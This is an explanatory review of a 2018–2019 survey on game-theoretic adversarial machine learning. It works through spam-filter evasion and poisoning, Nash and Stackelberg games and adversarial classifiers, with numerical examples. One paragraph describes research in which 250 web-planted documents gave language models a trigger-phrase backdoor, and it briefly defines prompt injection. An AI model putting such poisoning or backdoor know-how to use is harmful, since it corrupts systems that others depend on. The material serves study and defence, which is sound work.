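# Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi's survey of game-theoretic adversarial machine learning

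## The survey and the problem it addresses

*A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* is a nine-page article by the computer scientists Yan Zhou and Murat Kantarcioglu and the statistician Bowei Xi. It reviews research that uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to analyse a kind of contest common in computer security. One side trains a program to recognise something harmful, such as spam or a virus, and the other side alters the harmful thing until the program no longer recognises it. Researchers call the study of such contests adversarial machine learning.

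*WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* received the manuscript in January 2018, accepted it on 20 March and published it online at the end of April. The article then appeared in the journal's 2019 volume, so it can be dated to either year. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

Zhou, the first author, was in the computer science department of the University of Texas at Dallas and had published with Kantarcioglu since 2011, according to *Yan Zhou 0001* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography. Kantarcioglu, the corresponding author, was also at Dallas. He is now a professor at Virginia Tech and a faculty fellow of the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, according to Virginia Tech's *Murat Kantarcioglu* page. Xi has a doctorate in statistics from the University of Michigan and is an associate professor of statistics at Purdue University, according to her biography in Computing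 Reviews. Before the survey, the three wrote *Adversarial Learning* (August 2017), an essay for general readers that covers most of the same papers without the mathematics.

### Why a spammer defeats a spam filter

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. The learner, whoever trains and runs the classifier, collects old messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and has the program work out which attributes go with which label. An attribute, or feature, is any measured property of a message, such as whether a certain word occurs in it. The patterns the program finds are useful only if new mail resembles the old mail. Statisticians express this as the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which says that the training messages and all later ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

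Suppose the word "mortgage" occurs in 20 per cent of the spam in the training set and in 1 per cent of the legitimate mail. A filter that counts words will treat "mortgage" as twenty-to-one evidence of spam. But that ratio reflects only how spammers wrote while the training mail was being collected. Spammers who notice that these messages aren't getting through can write "mort.gage" instead and paste in a few sentences from a newspaper. The filter still has its rule about "mortgage", but hardly any spam now triggers it.

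Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, recount how spammers altered their messages to defeat early filters, and explain why this is worse than ordinary change in the data. Mail drifts anyway as new slang and new products appear, and some learning methods keep up with that drift, but they do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself. In the notation of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker (whoever alters data to defeat the classifier) replaces a malicious message x with a new message A(x). The best choice of A depends on the filter in use, so A changes when the learner improves the filter.

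A classifier's accuracy on untouched data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform against an opponent. Kantarcioglu and colleagues give the example of PDFrate, an online classifier for malicious PDF files. It was trained on 5,000 malicious documents and more than 100,000 harmless ones, and its reported accuracy was above 99 per cent. Šrndić and Laskov padded malicious files with dummy content, which lowered the classifier's score for them from nearly 100 per cent to about 33 per cent. They also found that possible defences worked only when the attack was exactly the one the defender had expected. A defender therefore needs a way to predict the attack, which game theory is supposed to provide.

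### Evasion and poisoning

Padding a PDF file is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes malicious items after training so that the classifier passes them. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. Zhou and colleagues concentrate on evasion, which had drawn more research. They also consider it more practical, because poisoning "often requires privileges to manipulate training data and their labels", whereas anybody can disguise a message. In their 2017 essay, they specify that a poisoner must get access to the training set, control the label on the poisoned item, and escape notice when the learner tests the classifier on clean data.

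This reason is weaker for spam filters than it looks. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, assuming that the attacker could only send email. An organisation that retrains its filter every week on incoming mail will also train on the attacker's mail. The attacker doesn't need to control any labels, because the attack messages are spam and the learner correctly labels them as spam. The damage comes from their content, which in the simplest version of the attack is an English dictionary of 98,568 words. After retraining, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the spam folder. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless.

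The attack is conspicuous. At about twice that number, the dictionary messages contained seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. The attack makes the filter block good mail, and it helps a spammer's own messages get through only if the frustrated user turns the filter off. Nelson and colleagues considerably weakened it by testing each message's effect on the filter before training on it. So of the three conditions in the 2017 essay, a check against clean data seems to be the main obstacle for an attacker, and getting access to the training set a much smaller one.

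The argument from access has become even weaker for large language models, because developers train them on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few hundred poisoned documents. With 250 of them, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase; 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, and nobody needs special privileges to put that many pages on the web. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, though, and when the team continued training on clean text after planting a different backdoor, its effect slowly wore off.

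The distinction between evasion and poisoning has lasted better than the ranking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps both as standard categories. It adds privacy attacks and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a language model text containing the attacker's own instructions.

### The vocabulary of games

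A made-up example illustrates all the terms. The learner can filter messages either by their words or by their links. The spammer has time to disguise the words or the links, but not both. The table shows how many of 100 spam messages get through.

| | Spammer disguises words | Spammer disguises links |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner filters on words** | 70 | 10 |
| **Learner filters on links** | 20 | 60 |

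A *payoff* is the number a player tries to maximize, and a cost is a negative payoff. The spammer's payoff is the number in the table, and the learner's is the negative of that number.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as in this table. Real spam does not quite fit, because the money a spammer spends on rewriting messages does not go to the learner.

A *minimax strategy* is the choice that minimizes one's worst possible loss. The word filter can let through 70 messages and the link filter at most 60, so a learner who must pick one picks the link filter.

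A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. No cell of the table qualifies. If the learner uses the link filter, the spammer disguises links. The learner then does better with the word filter, so the spammer disguises words, which makes the link filter better again, and the cycle repeats.

A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses among several actions at random, with fixed probabilities. If the learner applies the word filter to a random 40 per cent of messages and the link filter to the rest, 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40 messages get through when the spammer disguises words, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 get through when the spammer disguises links. The learner's loss therefore falls from 60 to 40 whichever disguise the spammer uses. If the spammer chooses each disguise with equal probability, 40 messages get through whichever filter the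 learner uses. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of mixed strategies is the game's Nash equilibrium.

All this assumes that neither player sees the other's move. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the *leader*) commits to a strategy, and the other (the *follower*) sees it and responds. An email provider leads when it installs a filter that spammers can then probe with test messages. If it commits to the link filter, the spammer disguises links and 60 messages get through. If the spammer leads instead and commits to disguising words, the provider responds with the link filter and only 20 get through.

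Moving first with a fixed choice is a disadvantage in this small game. But Zhou and colleagues also see advantages in moving first, since the learner can build the filter on attributes that are hard for the attacker to alter.

### How the survey sorts the games

The classification depends on three questions. The first is how far the players' interests are opposed. If the game is zero-sum, the learner can prepare for the worst case without knowing what the attacker wants. Globerson and Roweis did so for an attacker who deletes attributes, and El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis for data whose values the learner knows only to within an interval. Zhou, Kantarcioglu, Thuraisingham and Xi did something similar for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can. But the worst case may never occur, and a spam filter built for it blocks too much legitimate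 mail.

An attacker with its own costs will not try every possible attack. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. A learner who can estimate such costs need not guard against attacks that nobody would bother to make, but the game is then no longer zero-sum and is usually harder to solve. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer looked for conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

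The order of play also matters because it determines what each side knows. In a simultaneous game, each side must guess the other's move. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton have the attacker move first, as do Liu and Chawla, and the learner rebuilds the classifier after observing the attack. Brückner and Scheffer reversed the order in 2011, having the learner commit to a classifier that the attacker then studies.

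The remaining question is how many kinds of attacker there are. Some spammers want their advertisements read, while others want to flood the network, and a filter tuned to one kind may do badly against the other. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the leader knows only the probability of facing each type of follower. Paruchuri and colleagues devised an algorithm for solving such games, with a security patrol as leader and several types of criminal as followers. Zhou and Kantarcioglu applied the idea to classifiers.

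In the table an asterisk marks work by one or more of the survey's own authors.

| Kind of game | Papers that the survey describes |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous games | El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis, 2003; Dalvi and colleagues, 2004; Globerson and Roweis, 2006; Brückner and Scheffer, 2009; Zhou, Kantarcioglu, Thuraisingham and Xi, 2012* |
| Stackelberg games, attacker leads | Liu and Chawla, 2010; Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, 2011* |
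| Stackelberg games, learner leads | Brückner and Scheffer, 2011 |
| One learner, many types of attacker | Paruchuri and colleagues, 2008; Zhou and Kantarcioglu, 2016* |

Four more papers on worst-case learning, from 2002 to 2010, get a citation in the first group and no description.

The grouping is a little untidy. The degree of opposition has no row of its own, and the zero-sum papers appear under simultaneous games alongside papers that are not zero-sum. Zhou and colleagues list Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper as an example of zero-sum work, although it gives each player a separate loss function. The last row is a special case of the one above it, since the learner leads in both.

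### What the survey leaves out

Zhou and colleagues place two related subjects outside the scope of their survey. The first is generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training searches for a Nash equilibrium between the two. The second is the robustness of deep neural networks to perturbations, which are changes to an image so slight that a person would still classify it correctly.

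Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi already knew about attacks on deep networks. The 2017 essay reports an attack by Papernot and colleagues that fooled a deep network 97 per cent of the time while altering about 4 per cent of the input on average. In May 2018, just after the survey went online, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi's *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) addressed how to defend deep networks. It reported that adding a little random noise to a network's learned weights could raise its accuracy under attack by as much as 74.2 per cent. Xi's *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision* (2020) reviewed both fields together.

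A likelier reason is that attackers in the two fields work under different limits. In the lecture slides *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Xi points out that malicious samples in cybersecurity may come from a very different distribution, while adversarial images differ from clean ones by minor perturbations. A spammer may rewrite a message completely as long as it still sells something, but someone attacking an image classifier usually has to leave the picture looking the same. The spammer's limit concerns cost and usefulness, which fit easily into a payoff, whereas the image attacker's limit is on the distance from the original image.

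The boundary makes the survey dated. Eight of the ten papers in the table appeared in 2011 or earlier, and their classifiers are mostly those of the spam-filter years, such as support vector machines and naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence of each word as if the words were independent. The survey's one box on real-world attacks describes researchers who took control of a car's brakes and horn through its internal network. That attack involved no classifier, so the box neither makes the survey more current nor illustrates its subject.

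## Games in which both sides move at once

Zhou and colleagues classify the games in five of the ten main papers they survey as simultaneous, but only Brückner and Scheffer's is. In the other four, one side chooses its move in response to the other's.

### One attack and one reply

Dalvi and colleagues assign gains and losses to each player. In the simplest of their spam experiments, the attacker gains 20 for every spam message that gets through and loses 1 for every word added to it, so adding more than 20 words always results in a net loss. The learner gains 1 for each correct label, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate message it blocks.

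The learner starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, built as if there were no attacker. It gives each word a number, the logarithm of how much likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the numbers add up to more than a threshold. The attacker knows all these numbers. For each spam message, the attacker finds the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The learner then replies. For any incoming message x′, the learner works out which original spam messages the attacker would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

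P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The adapted filter uses this sum in place of the old probability of x′. It can therefore block an innocent-looking message if the attacker would turn common spam into that message.

One test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking good mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the attacker added words. The adapted filter missed 93 under the same attack. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, adapting the filter cut the misses from 408 to 164. These improvements are large, but the attacker in the test does exactly what the learner assumed, and each side knows the other's costs.

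This game is hard to see as simultaneous, because the attacker replies to a known filter and the learner replies to the attack. The best argument for the survey's label is that the learner never observes the attack and instead calculates it from the attacker's costs. Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium but decided against it, partly because there are too many possible strategies. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 possible messages and therefore 2 to the power 1,024 possible classifiers. They also thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally.

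Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010, dated 2011 in the survey), object that the attacker responds only to the initial filter and never to the adapted one. This is a fair criticism of the main model, since a spammer whose 20 extra words stopped working would try others. Dalvi and colleagues list the problem as future work, and they began to address it with a repeated game. In each round, the attacker trains a new naive Bayes filter on the adapted filter's decisions and works out how to beat the new filter. The adapted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the learner's payoff alternated between two values. Spammers add words typical of good mail, which then become signs of spam. The spammers drop them, and the words become typical of good mail again.

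### Preparing for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, treat the game as zero-sum and let the attacker delete up to K attributes from each item by setting them to zero. Their classifier multiplies each attribute x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results to get a score, written w·x. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of the score is the prediction. Training keeps the *hinge loss* small:

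max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prediction in this formula could be a probability. That must be a slip, because a probability is never negative, so every item labelled −1 would have a loss of at least 1, even if the classifier got it right.

The most harmful deletions are the K attributes that contribute most to the correct answer, that is, those with the largest values of y·w_j·x_j. If s is the sum of those K values, the worst-case loss is

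max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Suppose four attributes of a spam message contribute 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to its score, for a total of 3. Deleting the two largest contributions leaves a score of 0 and a loss of 1. If each attribute had contributed 0.75, the total would still be 3, but deleting any two would leave a score of 1.5 and no loss. Training on the worst-case loss therefore favours classifiers that spread their weight over many attributes. This training is still a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently, but it is much larger than the one for an ordinary support vector machine.

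Globerson and Roweis's model covers dead pixels in a camera as well as spam. It allows deletions from items of both classes, whereas a spammer can't alter other people's mail. On spambase, a public set of 4,601 messages described by 57 attributes, their classifier trained on only 50 messages and made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when nothing was deleted. On one author's own mail, it did better until about 20 of the 185 attributes were missing, and beyond that both methods did no better than a constant guess. In the tests on handwritten digits, the deletions were random and K was chosen using data with the same number of deletions, so the learner knew roughly how much damage to expect, which a spam filter's owner usually doesn't.

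The order of moves again conflicts with the survey's grouping. The learner chooses weights to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause with those weights, so the attacker in effect sees the classifier before choosing what to delete. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat minimax problems as a special case of the Stackelberg game.

### The adversarial support vector machine

Spammers can also add words or use some of them less often. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, let the attacker add an amount δ_j to each attribute of a malicious item, and they train a support vector machine against the worst such change. They offer two limits on δ_j. The *free-range* attack can move an attribute anywhere within its valid range, scaled by a constant C_f between 0 and 1:

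C_f (min_j − x_j) ≤ δ_j ≤ C_f (max_j − x_j)

If an attribute runs from 0 to 10 and its value is 4, then with C_f = 0.5 the attacker can lower it by up to 2 or raise it by up to 3.

The *restrained* attack only moves an attribute towards a target t_j, such as its average value in legitimate mail, and usually cannot get all the way there:

0 ≤ (t_j − x_j) δ_j ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |t_j − x_j| / (|x_j| + |t_j|)) (t_j − x_j)²

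The factor in front of the square is the share of the distance that the attacker can cover. For a value of 4 and a target of 1, the fraction inside the brackets is 3/5. With C_ξ = 1, the attacker can cover 40 per cent of the distance when C_δ = 1 and 82 per cent when C_δ = 0.3. The limit reflects the idea that a spam message becomes less useful as it moves away from its original form. A lower C_δ or a higher C_ξ means a stronger attack.

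With spam labelled +1, the learner chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimize

μ‖w‖² + Σ_spam max_δ max(0, 1 − w·(x + δ) − b) + Σ_legitimate max(0, 1 + w·x + b)

The first term penalizes large weights, and the other two are hinge losses, with the attacker's best move built into the one for spam. As written, this is awkward to solve because it multiplies two unknowns, w and δ. Zhou and colleagues get around this with duality. For fixed weights, the attacker's problem is a linear program, and every linear program that has a solution has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. For the free-range attack, the damage to the score equals the minimum of

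Σ_j C_f [u_j (x_j − min_j) + v_j (max_j − x_j)], where u_j − v_j = w_j and u_j, v_j ≥ 0

The unknowns u and v are multiplied only by known data, and δ no longer appears. The attacker's maximization has become a minimization, so it can be merged with the learner's. The result is a single convex problem, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

In the formula, the penalty on a positive weight grows with how far the attacker could lower that attribute, and the penalty on a negative weight grows with how far the attacker could raise it. Training therefore moves weight towards attributes that the attacker can't change much.

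### Does the restrained model hold up against any attack?

Zhou and colleagues write in the survey that the free-range model is often too pessimistic, while the restrained model gives "outstanding overall performance regardless of how severe the real attacks are". The 2012 experiments only partly support this.

For spambase, Zhou and colleagues trained on about 230 messages and averaged ten runs. They simulated attacks by moving each spam message towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. At strength 0 the spam message is unchanged, and at 1.0 it becomes a copy of the legitimate one. The table shows the share of messages classified correctly. The free-range figures come from a separate set of runs, in which the standard machine scored between 0.881 and 0.586.

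| Attack strength | Restrained (C_δ = 0.3) | Free-range (C_f = 0.5) | Standard machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.812 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.761 |
| 0.7 | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.686 |
| 1.0 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.591 |

At an attack strength of 0.7, the restrained model is 12 percentage points more accurate than the standard machine and loses less than 2 points when there is no attack, which is a worthwhile trade-off. At 1.0 the advantage is gone, and a filter that passed every message would do better, with an accuracy of 0.606, because 39.4 per cent of the messages are spam. At that strength the spam is a copy of a legitimate message, so no classifier could tell them apart, but it would no longer advertise anything. The failure therefore matters little in practice, although it does contradict the word "regardless".

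The free-range model does about as well as the restrained one here, although the survey's contrast between them suggests otherwise. The two differ much more clearly on a collection of 350,000 web pages. With C_f at 0.7 or more, the free-range model scored 0.606 at every strength, evidently by giving every page the same label. The restrained model (C_ξ = 0.5) scored 0.772 at strength 0.5, against 0.659 for the standard machine. At full strength, the restrained model's score fell to 0.454, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

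The survey's claim is weakest on artificial data in which the two classes overlap. The restrained model never beat the standard machine by more than 0.007. A mild free-range model (C_f = 0.1) did better, with 0.771 against 0.715 for the standard machine at attack strength 0.5, and it lost almost nothing when there was no attack. The choice of constants may explain the restrained model's weak result. Zhou and colleagues set C_δ to 1 in these runs, so an attribute could not move at all if its value and its target had opposite signs. The artificial data are scattered around zero, so the attacker assumed in training could often hardly move them.

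Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a simulated attack that matched neither of their models, so as not to bias the results, but the attack takes no account of the trained classifier. Although the learner trained for the worst case, the experiments measure its accuracy only against this fairly crude attack. They don't show how well it would perform against a spammer who had probed the filter and would first change the attributes with the most weight.

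### When a game has only one equilibrium

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studies a simultaneous game. The learner picks the weights of a linear classifier while the attacker picks a change to each message, and neither sees the other's choice. Each player tries to minimize the sum of a loss over all messages and a penalty called a *regularizer*. The learner is penalized for large weights and the attacker for distorting the messages.

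The survey's zero-sum label does not fit this game. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a spammer wants revenue and a filter's owner wants few errors, and that these aims conflict without being exact opposites. They state that even in the special case where the two losses are exact opposites, the game is not zero-sum, because each player still has a separate regularizer. If that special case has a unique equilibrium, however, one can find it by solving a related zero-sum game.

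Uniqueness matters because each player controls only its own part of an equilibrium. If there are two equilibria, the learner may play its part of one while the attacker plays its part of the other, which can leave the learner worse off than if it had played its minimax strategy. With only one equilibrium, rational players avoid this mismatch. An irrational attacker, willing to lose money just to hurt the learner, can still make the equilibrium strategy a worse choice than minimax.

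The survey gives one condition for uniqueness, that as the classifier's score for a message rises, one player's loss must rise and the other's fall. The 2009 theorem requires more than this:

- Both losses must be convex and twice differentiable in the score.
- Both regularizers must be strictly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere.
- Each player's set of possible moves must be non-empty, convex, closed and bounded, and have finitely many dimensions.

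Even with these conditions added, the proof doesn't work. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) reports that Kanzow found a flaw in it. The proof splits a matrix into two parts, shows that each part has a certain property, and concludes that their sum has it too, which does not follow. The theorem may still be true, but Zhou and colleagues, writing six years later, were wrong to present it as proved.

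The corrected theorem drops the condition on rising and falling losses and adds stricter ones. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, and the regularizers must be strong enough in combination. In the simplest version, with logistic losses and all messages counting equally, they are strong enough if the learner's regularization strength times the attacker's is at least 1. So the more easily the attacker can alter messages, the more strongly the learner must regularize its weights. A third, more technical condition concerns how much each message matters to each player. When Brückner and colleagues violated the regularization condition by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still found the same equilibrium every time. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

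Brückner and colleagues also tested their classifiers on real email in order of date, so the attacks came from actual spammers. Across four collections, the equilibrium version of the support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and worse in 2. A minimax version that, following Globerson and Roweis, assumed up to 25 deleted words per spam message was better than the ordinary one in 20 comparisons and worse in 30. This is better evidence than a simulation would be that preparing for the worst case can be too pessimistic. However, the equilibrium methods needed up to 150 times as much computing time, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew. Brückner and colleagues also could not estimate the attacker's regularization strength from recent mail, so they fixed it at a value that seemed to work.

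Whether the players move at the same time depends on what the attacker can find out. Brückner and colleagues argue that assuming the attacker knows the classifier is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish their security measures. But their model assumes that each side knows the other's cost function, which companies don't publish either. If the attacker can learn about the classifier before acting, Brückner and colleagues recommend a Stackelberg game instead.

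## Games in which one side moves first

Either side can move first in a Stackelberg game. An email provider moves first when spammers can probe its filter before they act. If the provider instead retrains the filter every night on what spammers sent that day, the spammers have in effect moved first.

### The attacker leads

In the game that Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues analyse, the attacker chooses a transformation T, which is a way of altering malicious items. The learner observes the altered items and adopts h_T, the classification rule with the lowest cost against them. The attacker can work out this reply in advance and can therefore calculate what each T would earn:

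W(T) = ∫ g(T, x) f_T(x) dx, taken over every x that h_T passes

Here f_T is the probability density of malicious items after the transformation, and g(T, x) is the profit from an item x that gets through. Blocked items earn nothing, so W(T) is the average profit per malicious item. The attacker picks the T that maximizes W(T).

This T and the learner's reply form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player makes the best available choice at every turn, even in situations that the game never reaches. This condition rules out empty threats. For example, an email provider might threaten to block all mail if spammers disguise any of theirs. Spammers can ignore this threat because, once they had disguised a little of their mail, blocking everything would hurt the provider more than it helped.

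### A spammer who knows when to stop

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues analyze a filter that looks for one warning sign, such as a blacklisted address. Spam makes up 80 per cent of all mail, and the sign appears in 80 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of good mail. The learner loses 1 for each spam message it passes and 3 for each good message it blocks. The spammer removes the sign from a share T of the spam that carries it.

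If the learner blocks only flagged mail, the average cost per message is

0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8T) + 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 + 0.64T

Blocking everything costs 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The two costs are equal at T = 19/32, or about 59 per cent. If the spammer removes more signs than that, the learner blocks all mail and the spammer earns nothing. (Above 29/32, the learner does better to block only the *unflagged* mail, but by then hardly any flagged spam is left to get through.)

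Removing signs also makes spam less profitable. A message that never had the sign earns 3 if it gets through, while one from which the spammer removed it earns 3 to the power a(T), where a(T) = 0.5(1 − T). The spammer's average profit still rises from 0.6 at T = 0 to about 1.19 at T = 19/32, so the spammer stops there. At that point 67.5 per cent of spam gets through, the learner's loss has risen from 0.22 to 0.6, and the filter is no better for the learner than blocking all mail.

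A learner that gives more weight to delivering good mail does even worse. If blocking a good message counts as six times as bad as passing spam, the spammer removes 13/16 of the signs, and the learner's best reply is to pass everything. Raising the penalty for disguise helps only if the penalty becomes very large. When Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues varied it, the spammer did not remove clearly fewer signs until removing one destroyed about seven-eighths of a message's value.

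### The same game with the learner leading

The table uses Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' numbers to show what happens if the order of play is reversed, so that the learner first announces a rule and keeps to it whatever the spammer does. They do not reverse the order themselves in this example.

| Learner's announced rule | Signs the spammer removes | Spam passed | Good mail blocked | Learner's cost |
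|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only unflagged mail | None | 80% | 90% | 1.18 |
| Block all flagged mail | All | 100% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Pass everything | None | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Block everything | Makes no difference | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Block a random 40% of flagged mail | None | 68% | 4% | 0.57 |

Blocking all flagged mail does badly because the spammer then removes every sign of spam. If the learner lets through at least 59.6 per cent of flagged mail, the spammer no longer gains by removing signs. The random rule in the last row lets through about as much spam as the attacker-led equilibrium but blocks much less good mail, so its loss is slightly lower than that of any fixed rule.

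The improvement is small, and it depends on an odd feature of the profit formula. Each sign the spammer removes lowers the profit from every originally flagged message, including those that keep the sign. If removing a sign reduced only that message's profit, the learner would have to let through about 76 per cent of flagged mail to eliminate the spammer's incentive to remove signs. The learner's loss would then be 0.66, and blocking everything would again be the best choice.

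A believable threat would help the learner far more. If the learner could commit to blocking all mail as soon as any sign went missing, the spammer would leave the signs alone and the cost would stay at 0.22. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi mention that their game could be extended to a learner who punishes the attacker even when this also harms the learner. An email provider seems unlikely to do this, since its customers would lose all their mail.

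### Which attributes keep working

The main practical use of the attacker-led game is to choose attributes before building a classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three attributes, each used alone. For each attribute, the good class has a mean of 1 and both classes have a standard deviation of 1. The error rates before the attack follow from these figures.

| Average in the bad class | Attacker's loss per unit of change | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
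|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The attribute that separates the classes best at the start ends up the worst, because the attacker can change it without penalty. The attribute with the largest penalty for changing it hardly deteriorates, but it never separated the classes very well. The attribute between these two performs best in the end, so neither initial accuracy nor the penalty is enough on its own to choose by.

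With many attributes, the best T is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues write that the 2011 work computes the equilibrium with integer programming and simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse solutions less and less often as it runs. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues do describe simulated annealing, but for their larger simulations and their case study they use a shortcut that calculates the attacker's best change to each attribute separately. This can underestimate the attacker. In one test with two attributes, the shortcut gave an error rate of 3.4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent at the exact equilibrium.

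The case study uses 5,850 records from Lending Club, an online lender whose applicants could lie about some of their details. A naive Bayes classifier distinguished good loans from bad with 89.95 per cent accuracy before any changes. When applicants could alter every attribute for free, accuracy fell to about 61 per cent (61.52 in the text and 61.25 in the table). When Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assumed that improving any of five attributes, such as the credit score, would cost an applicant $500 per step, accuracy was 72.28 per cent. Penalties between $300 and $600 gave similar results. The classifier reached 70.92 per cent using only the half of the attributes that best withstood manipulation.

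Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that the lender need not prepare for the worst case, a precaution that might force it to raise everybody's interest rate. The data are a weak basis for this advice. Many of the bad loans are applications that had been removed from the site, sometimes only because of missing paperwork. To turn them into bad loans, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues cut the applicants' incomes to a third, tripled their debt ratios and lowered their credit scores. The 89.95 per cent therefore partly measures how well a classifier can detect these edits. The borrowers' lies are also computed, and nobody checked them against what dishonest borrowers do.

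### Who is really leading?

The learner chooses the attributes and the type of classifier before the attacker makes the supposed first move. Kantarcioglu and Xi acknowledge that their model leaves out this step, which they think gives the learner the advantage. A learner who dislikes the predicted equilibrium can choose other attributes, make some of them harder to fake, or switch to another algorithm. The full order of play is therefore learner, attacker, learner, and the survey's label "adversary as leader" describes only the last two moves.

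In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) object that an attacker who moves first has to reveal how the data will change before the learner commits to a classifier. The learner then faces an ordinary training problem, which hardly seems adversarial. The objection is strong for a filter that stays in place for months but weaker for one that its owner retrains every day.

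In the spam example, once the learner has settled on blocking flagged mail, the spammer could raise the average profit from 1.19 to 1.40 by removing all the remaining signs. The spammer holds back only because it expects the learner to respond quickly, although Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a state that neither side has a reason to leave. Xi finds a similar pattern in a different game, where attacks are mild when the defender moves second and strong when the defender moves first. So the equilibrium predicts a filter's long-run performance only if the learner retrains faster than the attacker can exploit the current filter.

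Liu and Chawla (2010) also let the attacker move first, but they treat the game as a maximin problem, in which the attacker maximizes a payoff that the learner's reply minimizes. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model therefore needs only the attacker's payoff function, whereas Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's.

### The learner commits to a classifier

Brückner and Scheffer's learner chooses the weights w of a linear classifier, and the attacker sees them before changing each message x into x′. With n messages that all count equally, the attacker minimizes

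(1/n) Σ [ℓ_A(w·x′) + (ρ_A/2)‖x′ − x‖²]

The loss ℓ_A grows as the message's spam score w·x′ rises, and the other term is the cost of altering the message. The learner minimizes

(1/n) Σ ℓ_L(w·x′, y) + (ρ_L/2)‖w‖²

where y is the correct label and every x′ is the attacker's best reply to w. If several replies suit the attacker equally well, the learner assumes the most damaging one. This is a *bilevel* problem, because one optimization problem appears as a condition inside another. Such problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

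Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that is much easier. If attributes can take any value, and ℓ_A is convex and smooth, the attacker's best reply is always

x′ = x − (ℓ_A′/ρ_A) w

where ℓ_A′ is the slope of the loss at the new score. The attacker moves each message directly against the weights, since that lowers the score most for a given distance. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, the slope is 1 and ρ_A is 10. The attacker then lowers the two attributes by 0.2 and 0.1, and the score falls by 0.5. The learner no longer has to search over all possible changes, because a single number per message describes the attack. The remaining problem is still not convex, so standard software may find only a local optimum.

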